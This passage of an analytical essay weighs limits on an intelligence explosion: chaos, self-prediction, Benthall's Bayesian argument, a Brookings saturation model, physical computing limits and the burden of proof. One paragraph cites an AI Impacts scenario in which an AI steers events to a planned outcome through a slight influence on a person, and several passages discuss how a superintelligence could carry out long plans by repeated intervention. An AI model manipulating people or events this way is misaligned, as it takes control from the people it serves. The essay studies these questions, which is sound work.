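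These forecasts were made in hindsight, because adjusting the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's faults, since the adjusted conditions reduced a second model's error by at most 21%. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to include small eddies, and Palmer describes tests in which another machine-learning model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. Vonich and Hakim therefore showed that starting conditions exist from which a model can stay close to the real weather for a month, but not that a forecaster could find them in time. Still, where even this well-known limit lies is less certain than the pinball calculation might suggest.

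Many useful predictions are also still possible in chaotic systems. For example, we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

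### Control without long-range prediction

Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at ramps where its path is predictable, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the forum version of the same analysis, quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Their main limit is fatigue, which a machine wouldn't have.

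Frequent correction can stop errors from building up. Suppose a machine can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error grows fivefold to half a millimeter, the machine corrects it, and the next bounce starts again from a tenth of a millimeter. The ball could stay on course for a thousand bounces, although nobody could have predicted its path from the first shot. But this works only if the machine can act on the ball quickly and precisely enough.

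Chaos therefore rules out some dramatic stories about superintelligence more clearly than it rules out superintelligence itself. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events that ends exactly as the AI planned. No intelligence could calculate such a chain in advance, but an AI that could watch events and intervene repeatedly would not need to.

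AI Impacts also compares three games to show that some tasks leave more room than others to improve on human ability. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, because most people already play perfectly, while programs have shown that chess leaves plenty. There is very little room with long sequences of pinball bounces, because the task is too hard for anyone. It is unclear how many important tasks resemble pinball. AI Impacts doubts that people with specialized AI tools could generally keep up with a superintelligence, because many things that people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable.

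Another reply, from *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, is that if chaos prevented a machine from planning well enough to achieve difficult goals, it would also have prevented people from doing so. A critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which is hard to believe given continued scientific progress.

AI research doesn't seem to depend on long forecasts of chaotic systems. Two training runs that start from different random numbers usually end with different internal settings but similar test scores. Researchers care about the scores, which they can measure after each run instead of predicting years ahead.

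### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An AI that makes important decisions is part of the world it has to predict. If it manages a large investment fund, for example, its forecast of a share price affects what it buys, and what it buys affects the price. The AI may be able to find a forecast that remains correct after it acts on it. But if a device reads the forecast of its own behavior and does the opposite, no forecast of that behavior can be correct. Legg's sequence is unpredictable for the same reason.

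A computer can't run a complete simulation of the world it is part of, because the simulation would have to include the computer, the simulation running on it, the simulation inside that simulation, and so on. An AI can store a full description of its own design, as von Neumann's self-copying machine did, but in general it can't work out all its future calculations before it performs them.

This does limit foresight, but an exact prediction is rarely necessary. A builder can estimate how long a house will take without simulating every thought the crew will have. Likewise, a self-improving AI can make a change, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. It can find out whether its successor is a better programmer without foreseeing everything the successor will do. However, a developer who wants a guarantee that the successor will behave well has a harder problem.

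The limit on prediction matters more when several advanced systems compete. A system may be able to predict much weaker rivals in detail, but it can't reliably predict an equal that can run a copy of it and do the opposite of what the copy predicts. A world with many systems of similar ability would therefore be harder for each to predict, which could keep any one of them from carrying out a long plan even as all of them became more capable.

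### Benthall's argument that prediction resists self-improvement

Benthall applies limits on prediction to Bostrom's formula, in which growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Becoming more intelligent in any field partly means getting better at predicting what will happen in it. Benthall argues that if prediction is hard to improve, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion by changing itself.

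The argument models prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the probability that a predictor gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the data D. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely they are overall. The result, P(H|D), is the probability that the hypothesis deserves after the data are in. Benthall identifies four ways to improve such a predictor:

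- **Accuracy:** The predictor can follow the rule more exactly, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed:** It can use faster methods, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior:** It could start with better probabilities. Benthall holds that it has no intelligent way to choose them, because any good reason to change them would come from data.
- **Data:** It can learn from more informative data, and Benthall gives no upper bound for this. But the data have to come from outside.

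Benthall concludes that a system could not produce an intelligence explosion by changing its own algorithms, because the barriers are too high, and that it would need better hardware and data.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a bound in the limit doesn't show that progress stops or slows just above human ability. Perfect play is a hard bound in chess, yet programs became far better than people without reaching it. To rule out an explosion, Benthall would have to show that AI systems are already near the bounds or that progress toward them becomes very slow early on.

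There is good reason to think the bound on accuracy is far away. A perfect calculation with 50 separate yes-or-no unknowns may have to cover about 10^15 combinations, and 300 unknowns have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. This exponential growth makes perfect prediction impossible, so any practical system has to approximate. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, and a better approximation can bring large gains.

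The limit on the prior is partly a matter of definition. An AI can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence, but it can give its successor assumptions based on everything it has learned. Benthall would count this as an improvement from data, but the successor would still begin with an advantage its predecessor lacked.

A narrower and more plausible claim is that a system that only rearranges what it already has will eventually need new hardware or new information. Zenil's result about training by imitation supports a similar conclusion. But AI companies buy chips and collect data all the time, so the claim applies to few systems. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive and that the difficulty of getting hardware and data depends on the environment.

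### What intelligence cannot do without experiments

Thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but often not to zero. Suppose a disease has a million equally likely explanations, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Any method needs at least 20 experiments to be sure of finding the right explanation, because each experiment is guaranteed to rule out at most half of those that remain. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time would need about half a million experiments on average.

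In this example, greater intelligence could reduce the number of experiments from half a million to 20, but no lower, so it can't make experiments unnecessary. Real experiments are noisier, and it may be impossible to design one that splits the possibilities evenly, so the achievable number will usually be higher than 20.

Slow tests also limit what faster thinking can achieve, as in the earlier example of a five-year medical trial. A commenter in the pinball discussion points out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it.

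Another commenter compares resources to the extra stones a weaker player can receive as a handicap in the game of Go. Even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough of them. Intelligence likewise can't overcome every disadvantage in equipment, materials or information. The commenter who gave the vaccine example replied that people are trying to give AI as many stones as they can. Access to laboratories, robots and money depends on people's decisions, so it's a weaker kind of limit than one proved by a theorem.

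### The Brookings model of saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, model what happens when intelligence becomes abundant but physical resources do not. They divide the economy into a physical sector, such as machines, buildings and hands-on work, and an intelligence sector, which covers work that people or AI can do remotely. Output Y depends on the contributions of the two sectors, P and I:

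Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ describes how easily one sector can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the sectors are complements, which means that more of one is not much use without more of the other. Better teaching materials, for example, still need a teacher and a classroom.

If P stays fixed and I grows without limit, a negative ρ makes I^ρ shrink toward zero. Output then approaches:

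Maximum Y = τ^(1/ρ) × P

In the baseline, τ is 0.2 and ρ is about −0.67. If both sectors start at 1, so does output. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to about 4.4, and a hundred times as much raises it to about 8.7. No amount of intelligence can raise output much above 11.

The height of this ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The table keeps τ at 0.2 and P at 1.

| ρ | How easily intelligence replaces physical input | Maximum output |
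|---|---|---|
| −1 | With great difficulty | 5 |
| −0.67 | With difficulty | About 11 |
| −0.1 | Fairly easily | About 9.8 million |
| 0.25 | Easily | No limit |

The paper's simulations use all four values of ρ, which lead to very different futures. Nobody has measured ρ directly. Kording and Marinescu took the baseline value from estimates of how easily capital and labor replace each other in American manufacturing, and they chose τ for illustration. The ceiling of 11 is therefore an example rather than a forecast. But in the model, if intelligence and physical resources are complements, fast growth in AI alone can't produce unlimited economic growth.

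The ceiling also rises with physical input, so twice as many factories, machines and workers would double it. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. Robots that build more robots might make capital input grow much faster, but the model doesn't include this possibility. Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve far more slowly than AI software because robot prices have fallen more slowly.

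The model doesn't limit how intelligent machines can become. In its simulations, the amount of AI doubles every 6 or 24 months and keeps doubling even after AI does all the work in the intelligence sector. Output still levels off when the sectors are complementary. An intelligence explosion and a saturated economy could therefore happen together, for example if machines became very capable but could achieve little more with the available resources.

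A shortage of physical resources could slow the growth of intelligence if better AI needed more chips, power stations or experiments, and physics also limits how much computing a given amount of energy can support. But Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that machine intelligence may bring better returns when used to improve itself than when used to improve physical goods. They cite evidence that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, while patents in general have become less disruptive. Whether a shortage of chips holds back AI research depends on how well researchers can replace large experiments with better ideas, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

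Undecidability, chaos and scarce materials restrict what a very intelligent machine could accomplish, but none of them implies a maximum level of machine intelligence. A machine that could not forecast next month's weather or build a car without steel could still design a better successor.

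## Whether a hard bound can be established in advance

Every AI runs on a physical machine, and this gives a more general argument for a ceiling than any theorem about particular problems. It assumes nothing about how the AI works or what it is trying to do:

1. A finite region with a finite amount of energy can store only so many bits and perform only so many operations per second.
2. Everything an AI does, it does by storing and processing bits.
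3. A machine with a finite number of bits can be in only a finite number of states, so on any fixed measure of capability at least one possible machine is the best.
4. The capability of an AI in a finite region therefore has a maximum.

The third premise is a priori, since any finite set of numbers has a largest member. The first is not a priori, because mathematics permits a "Zeno machine" that, like Solomonoff's ever-faster computers, halves the time for each successive step and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that some physical theories would allow this if they fully described the world, but that modern physics puts severe barriers in the way. The second premise also concerns the physical world. Most scientists accept that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues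 (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

An AI could enlarge its region by spreading into space, but no faster than light. After t years it can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, whose volume grows as t³. The volume grows by 3% between year 100 and year 101, but by only 0.3% between year 1,000 and year 1,001. Exponential growth in computing power must therefore end eventually, and computing power can never become infinite in a finite time.

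The argument seems sound, and hardly anyone in this debate rejects its conclusion. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy similarly argues that the supply of matter puts an upper limit on intelligence, and adds that we are obviously far from it.

### The physical limits in numbers

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

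E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) compares this figure with the efficiency of chips and brains. Nvidia's R200, an AI chip that entered volume production in 2026, performs about 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule at its lowest precision, which is 14 million times lower. The comparison is rough because one such operation involves several bits. If each operation erased 100 bits, the chip would still use about 140,000 times the minimum energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sharma cites estimates that it performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. On those estimates, it is 2 to 200 times as efficient as the chip but still far from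 Landauer's limit.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain could perform up to 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, each erasing 128 bits. Landauer's minimum for that is 2.37 watts, close to the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. But this estimate assumes at least 60 times as many operations as Sharma's range allows, each at a precision that noisy nerve cells are unlikely to have. At 10^16 operations per second, still erasing 128 bits each, the minimum would be about 0.004 watts. Landauer's formula is exact, but nobody knows how close the brain is to the limit, because nobody agrees on what counts as one of its operations.

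Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation with reversible steps, which erase nothing and so have no minimum energy use. A real computer still has to correct errors, and discarding them releases heat. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recounts that von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must release the amount of heat given by Landauer's limit. He mistook a limit on one way of computing for a limit on all of them, and anyone who proposes a hard bound could make the same mistake.

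Speed has a limit of its own, because a system with more energy can change from one state to another faster. Hans Bremermann proposed an early version that works out at about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter. Other physicists objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle, though *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* reports that later work partly vindicated him. Lloyd uses a newer theorem:

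Operations per second ≤ 2E / (π × ħ)

E is the system's energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Counting all the mass of one kilogram as energy through E = mc² gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50, four times Bremermann's figure.

Nobody is likely to build such a machine. To use all its energy and memory, a one-kilogram computer the size of a laptop would have to become a plasma at over 500 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in 10 billion operations, correcting those errors would require it to take in and release about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd therefore also estimates what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do if each atomic nucleus stored one bit.

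| System | Operations per second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, middle estimate | 10^16 | 1 |
| Nvidia R200 chip, lowest precision | 5 × 10^16 | 5 |
| Kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^24 |
| Kilogram with all its mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5 × 10^34 |

There is also a limit on memory. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound on the entropy, and so on the information, that a sphere of radius R can hold. In bits, it is:

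Information ≤ 2π × E × R / (ħ × c × ln 2)

*How does the entropy/information bound work?* explains that the bound came from thought experiments about lowering an object to the edge of a black hole. If the bound didn't hold, total entropy would seem to fall, violating a version of the second law of thermodynamics. For a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same kilogram is about 2 × 10^31 bits, roughly 75 billion times smaller. The two figures are consistent because an upper bound can be correct even if nothing ever gets near it.

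The figures also change when physicists take more effects into account. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* includes gravity and finds limits for Lloyd's laptop that are a thousand times stricter for parallel computing and a billion times stricter for serial computing. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, however, the serial limit falls only from 10^40 to 10^39. The corrected limits are still far above the computing speed of a brain.

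Fast growth could still reach such a limit fairly soon. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold per year for six decades. If computing power per kilogram grew at that rate from the R200's level, it would reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter in about 130 years. If it grew tenfold per year, it would take 23 years. Physical limits guarantee that an explosion in computing power would end, possibly within a lifetime, but by then a kilogram of computer would have the computing power of about 10^24 brains.

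### Lower ceilings that people could raise

An explosion could stop long before it reached the limits of physics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of ceiling, roughly from highest to lowest. The last column of the table adds what it would take to get past each.

| Ceiling on | Example | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments | Nothing |
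| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star | Reaching other stars |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Little data on knowledge that people don't put into words | More data, or learning from less |
| The starting system | A first AI that lacks some ability it needs to go on | Help from people or another AI |

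The lower ceilings are more likely to stop an explosion first, but they are also easier to remove. Yudkowsky's example of an optimizing compiler that runs on its own code illustrates the lowest one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, expects that this might make the compiler 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds no faster at all. The compiler can't get past that ceiling by itself, but a programmer with a new idea could write a better compiler.

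Hardware and energy together set another fairly low ceiling. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, of which data centers account for about 0.24%. Sharma estimates that chips in real use perform about 10^12 operations per joule. If all of humanity's energy went into such chips, they would provide the raw computing power of about 2 billion brains, give or take a factor of ten, which may be less than one for every person alive. This ceiling applies only to today's chips and energy supply. Chips a thousand times as efficient would raise it a thousandfold.

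Thorstad's physical argument also concerns this kind of ceiling. He points out that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and that each new factory costs billions of dollars. He concludes that growth will probably slow while engineers look for ways around these obstacles, and perhaps afterward. This is a good reason to expect delays but much weaker evidence of a final ceiling, because a limit on transistor size does not apply to computers that don't use transistors.

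The ceilings likely to matter first are the hardest to establish in advance. Physicists can calculate Lloyd's limit without knowing anything about the machine, because it applies to every machine. Finding the ceiling for neural networks would require knowing how good the best possible neural network is. Showing that no other algorithm could do better would require covering algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical arguments that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call them neither complete nor conclusive.

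Low ceilings also affect where different explosions would end. Yampolskiy suggests that all self-improving systems would converge on the same design, whatever they started from. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, they would all reach it and then look for the shortest program that performs at that level. Ord objects to the common assumption that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence. If one system runs out of data and another reaches the limit of its type of algorithm, they could stop at very different levels.

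### Whether more computing power means more intelligence

A limit on computing power implies a limit on intelligence only if we know how the two are related, and Hutter shows that the relation is not simple. If a simulated world and everyone in it run twice as fast, the inhabitants notice no change inside their world and make the same decisions as before, though the outside world seems slower to them. If only one inhabitant speeds up, that person has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can extract from a fixed amount of information.

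Hutter finds it implausible that intelligence could explode on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, but he gives no calculation. His view conflicts with the models of Davidson and colleagues, in which software research can produce singular growth with a fixed supply of chips. By the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012 about threefold per year. Over a decade, that rate reduces the requirement by a factor of about 59,000. However, researchers used ever more computing power to find those improvements, so it is unclear what they could have achieved with a fixed amount.

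Hutter also describes a ceiling on intelligence that does not depend on physics. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as average performance on every task that a computer could generate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Scores fall between 0 and 1, and an imaginary agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. It would need unlimited computation, so no real machine can run it, but real machines can approximate it more and more closely.

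Intelligence provably has a maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure, partly because of how they score it. Hutter points out that as a chess program's score I rises toward 1, the score for perfect play, 1/(1 − I) rises toward infinity, just as the number of tasks per mistake does when a success rate nears 100%. He thinks the bounded scale is more natural for chess, but adds that near the top a tiny lead might decide the outcome, as it does in a sprint.

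How far people are below AIXI matters more, but nobody can say, because no one can calculate a person's average performance over all computable tasks. Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference is not just speed. He also mentions the possibility that people are already nearly as good as anything could be at achieving their goals, which he doubts but "cannot rule … out".

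### Attempts to prove a limit by logic alone

A proof that a machine can't improve itself would make these distances irrelevant, and Yampolskiy sketches one. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that can, the rewriting would be part of a method for solving the problem. The original program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

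The sketch uses "cannot solve" in two senses. At first it means that the program in its current form can't solve the problem, and later that the program could never solve it by any route, including self-modification. By the same reasoning, a child who can't read could never learn to. The sketch also ignores running time. A program that needs a million years to solve a problem might be able to write one that needs a minute. The sketch doesn't fit what has already happened either, since AlphaEvolve found ways to shorten the training of language models, which are part of AlphaEvolve itself.

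Yampolskiy also compares self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine. That comparison would hold only if intelligence were conserved, as energy is, and there is no known law that it is. Evolution produced people from much less intelligent ancestors without using any intelligence.

Yampolskiy reports a result by Matt Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If a program rewrites itself n times without any outside information, the first version and the number n are enough to describe the final version. Writing n takes about log₂(n) binary digits, so a million rewrites add at most about 20 binary digits of complexity, plus a small constant.

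Mahoney's result is a hard bound that can be established in advance, but a short program can still be extremely capable. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game needs only a few pages of code, though it would take far too long to run. Researchers mostly want a better AI to find good answers faster, and Mahoney's result does not limit that. It also doesn't apply to a system that learns from experiments, users or new data, since these all supply outside information.

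### From a limit somewhere to a limit nearby

*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, reviews limits from mathematics, computing and physics, and concludes that self-improvement would be extremely laborious, though still much faster than human research. A commenter replied that the post had convincingly shown that limits exist, but that nothing in it ruled out a takeoff lasting one second. The commenter didn't expect such a takeoff, but meant that the listed limits don't show how far or how fast improvement can go. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about their own list, which runs from the speed of light to Gödel's theorem. They say it gives little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could cure aging or simulate a human brain.

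The existence of a limit does not show that it is probably near. People sometimes try to infer this by treating all positions as equally likely, but the probability they get depends on the range they choose. Suppose the limit is somewhere between human level and 10 billion times human level. This range contains ten tenfold bands (1 to 10 times human level, 10 to 100 times, and so on), so if the limit is equally likely to be in each band, there is a 10% chance that it is in the nearest one. If the range goes up to 10^30 times human level, there are 30 bands and the chance falls to about 3%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

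The scale matters even more than the range. If every level of capability in the ten-band example, rather than every band, is equally likely to be the ceiling, the chance that the ceiling is in the nearest band falls from 10% to less than one in a billion, because almost all of the levels are in the top band.

A specific reason to expect a ceiling near human level would be much more informative. One candidate is that language models learn largely from text people wrote. Suppose we give a 20% chance that this, or something like it, stops AI within the nearest band, and spread the other 80% evenly as before. The total chance for the nearest band is then 28% with ten bands and about 23% with 30. The assumed range now makes little difference, because most of that total comes from the specific reason. Unlike the bare existence of a limit, this reason can also be tested. In chess and Go, for example,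 programs that learned by playing themselves became far better than any person.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones. They cite advantages that grow with computing power, such as how fast an AI can read and how many copies of it can run. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling at exactly human level, but it supports gains in speed and numbers more directly than gains in the quality of thought.

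### Who has to prove what

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. He says extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before considering the evidence for it. His example is a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks it isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or that a few considerations support it.

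Bayes' rule shows how much the starting probability of an explosion matters. Evidence that is ten times as likely with an explosion as without one raises a starting probability of 1% to only about 9%, but raises one of 20% to about 71%.

The dispute is mostly about the starting probability, which depends on which past processes one compares an explosion with. Thorstad compares it with processes such as population growth, which sped up and then slowed. Hutter cites Hanson's comparison with the world economy, which doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the invention of farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each change made growth at least 60 times as fast, so a large and lasting acceleration has happened before. But two changes are a small sample, and neither produced anything like growth to infinity within 18 months.

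The claim that intelligence has a ceiling just above human level is also a strong one. It implies that evolution, which faced constraints that machines don't, happened to produce intelligence close to the best that any machine could achieve. Someone who rejects an intelligence explosion for lack of evidence can't consistently assume a nearby ceiling without evidence.

Thorstad does not need that assumption. Many possibilities lie between the two claims, in which AI improves far beyond people but never at an explosive pace, and his argument supports them all equally. He is right that sustained hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence, and nobody has provided it. But doubts about hyperbolic growth are not evidence of a ceiling, and they have less force against weaker predictions, such as AI research going several times as fast for a few years.

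### What a useful bound would have to prove

Some hard bounds can be established in advance and are close to what existing methods already achieve. Suppose a computer has to sort 1,000 names and can learn their order only by comparing two at a time. There are 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and each comparison has two possible results, so any method needs at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 8,530. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so no system, however intelligent, could reduce the worst case by more than about 5%.

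This bound is informative because it limits a quantity people care about, covers every method that works by comparing pairs of names, and is close to what existing programs achieve. But it doesn't apply to a program that uses the letters in each name, for example by putting all the names starting with A in one pile. Similarly, Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible computing.

A bound on the intelligence explosion would need the same features:

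- It would have to use a measure of capability that matters, such as the ability to design better AI, and show where people are on it.
- It would have to cover every design that developers could adopt, including new kinds of hardware, larger teams and systems that gather their own data.
- It would have to put the maximum close enough to human level to stop AI before it far exceeds people.

The physical limits meet the second condition but not the other two. Recent work has tried to connect these limits to a measure of intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) presents theorems about the trade-off between an AI's intelligence and its energy use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measures of the same kind, but describes limits on the scale of Landauer's as reference points far beyond current hardware. It presents the measures as useful now for comparing systems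 on the same test.

A proof about the process of improvement might be more useful than one about the final level of intelligence. Like the lower bound for sorting, it could show that finding the next improvement takes at least a certain amount of computation or number of experiments, and that this minimum rises faster than the improvements increase the machine's capacity to do that work. Such a proof would rule out an explosion even if no one knew how intelligent a machine can be. But it would have to hold for every method of finding improvements, including methods that only a more intelligent machine would think of.

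## Why imagination is a poor guide to where limits lie

Nobody has proved a bound on the intelligence explosion that covers every design and lies close to human level, so people often rely on what they can imagine. This leads to two inferences that fail for different reasons. Some people imagine intelligence rising without end and conclude that it can. Others can't imagine a mind far above ours and conclude that none is possible.

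### What people can imagine and what can exist

David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible. Philosophers have since been more careful to distinguish logical possibility, which requires only that something involve no contradiction, from physical possibility, which also requires that the laws of nature allow it. A mental picture is weak evidence of either, because it can leave out the detail that makes the thing impossible.

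For centuries inventors drew wheels that were supposed to turn forever. Weights hang from hinged arms around the rim. The arms swing outward on the descending side, which gives the weights more leverage, and fold inward on the rising side. The descending side therefore seems able to keep the wheel turning. But at any moment more of the weights are on the rising side, which is easy to miss in the drawing. Their greater number makes up for their shorter leverage, so the wheel stops.

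Faster-than-light travel is just as easy to picture, since a film can show a ship speeding up without showing the energy required. No finite amount of energy can get a ship to the speed of light. Getting it to 99% of that speed takes nearly five times as much energy as getting it to 90%, and getting it to 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much as getting it to 99%.

Imagination can miss contradictions too. For two thousand years people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. They could easily picture succeeding, but in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no such construction exists.

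Chalmers distinguishes what seems conceivable at first from what would still seem conceivable after perfect reasoning. The second might be a good guide to logical possibility, but people only ever have the first. Even with perfect reasoning, they would still need observation to learn what physics allows.

Someone who imagines intelligence rising forever is probably picturing a line on a graph, or a series of machines that each outwit the last. Neither picture includes chips, electricity or experiments. If matter and energy are finite, physics sets a maximum and intelligence can't rise forever. But people would imagine the same thing whether that maximum were just above human level or 10^24 times higher.

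### Solutions that nobody could recognize in advance

Conversely, failing to imagine how something could be done tells us little about whether it is possible. MIRI gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner, which cools a room by compressing a gas and letting it expand. That person could study every part and still not see that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. Without knowing that law, they could not have imagined the solution themselves.

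We should expect to have trouble imagining how minds far above ours would solve problems, whether or not such minds are possible. Because this failure is about equally likely in both cases, it is hardly evidence for either. Believers in superintelligence can't cite it as support, since we also fail to imagine how impossible things, such as perpetual motion machines, would work.

People can often recognize a result even when they can't follow the method. The person from 1517 would notice that the room was cool, and a chess player who can't explain a program's moves still knows who won. Testing what machines achieve is therefore more informative than trying to imagine what goes on inside a greater mind.

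### How Carnot and Shannon found real limits

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a heat engine can get from a given amount of heat. The steam engines of the time turned only a few percent of their heat into work, and nobody could tell by looking at them how much better an engine might be. Carnot worked it out by reasoning about an ideal engine that can also run backward, using work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one. In modern terms:

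1. Suppose some other engine gets more work from the same heat than the reversible engine does.
2. Part of that work could drive the reversible engine backward and return all the heat to the hot side.
3. The rest would be left over, and the pair could repeat the cycle forever, producing work from nothing but the warmth of their surroundings.

That would be a perpetual motion machine, so no engine can beat the reversible one. Carnot wrongly believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, and later physicists had to repair the proof, but the conclusion survived. With temperatures in kelvins, the limit is:

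Maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

An engine that runs between boiling water and a room at 20°C can never turn more than about 21% of its heat into work. With steam at 600°C, the limit is about 66%. Engineers could use the formula for this limit to calculate it and to see how to raise it. The formula rests on the impossibility of perpetual motion, which people had learned from long experience of failed machines, not from finding such machines hard to imagine.

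Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is an even stronger case against trusting intuition about limits. It contradicted the general assumption among engineers that an error rate close to zero meant a speed close to zero. If noise on a line flips one binary digit in ten, the obvious remedy is to send every digit several times and let the receiver take a majority vote. Three copies reduce the error rate to 2.8%, and five to about 0.9%. Getting below one error in a million takes 23 copies, which cuts the speed of the line to about 4% of its original value.

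Shannon proved that it doesn't. Every noisy line has a capacity, and for this one it is:

Capacity = 1 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.53

Shannon's 1948 theorem showed that some code can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any speed below 53% of the original, but that no code can do so above 53%. This hard limit is about 12 times the speed achieved by repeating each digit 23 times. Before 1948, people had intuitively put the limit far too low. Shannon's proof did not provide a practical code, and engineers did not publish practical codes that came close to the limit until 1993.

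Carnot could find a limit on the work obtained from heat, and Shannon on the digits sent without error, because each had an exact definition of what he was limiting. Intelligence has no exact definition that everyone accepts.

### Biases in judging growth

Imagination also errs predictably, for example by underestimating exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabino Sagaria asked people to continue series that grew exponentially. One was a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. At the same rate it would reach about 22,000 after another five. In such experiments, often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth first did not improve their answers.

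If AI capability is growing exponentially, exponential-growth bias makes people expect too little of it, which can make an explosion seem less likely than it is. A level that the trend would reach in five years feels generations away. But people also underestimate obstacles that grow exponentially, which can make diminishing returns seem less serious than they are. Suppose each improvement in AI takes twice as much computing power as the last. After 30 improvements, the next one takes about a billion times as much as the first, while someone who thinks in straight lines might guess 30 times.

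People who have learned about the bias can overcorrect by assuming that exponential growth must be extremely fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

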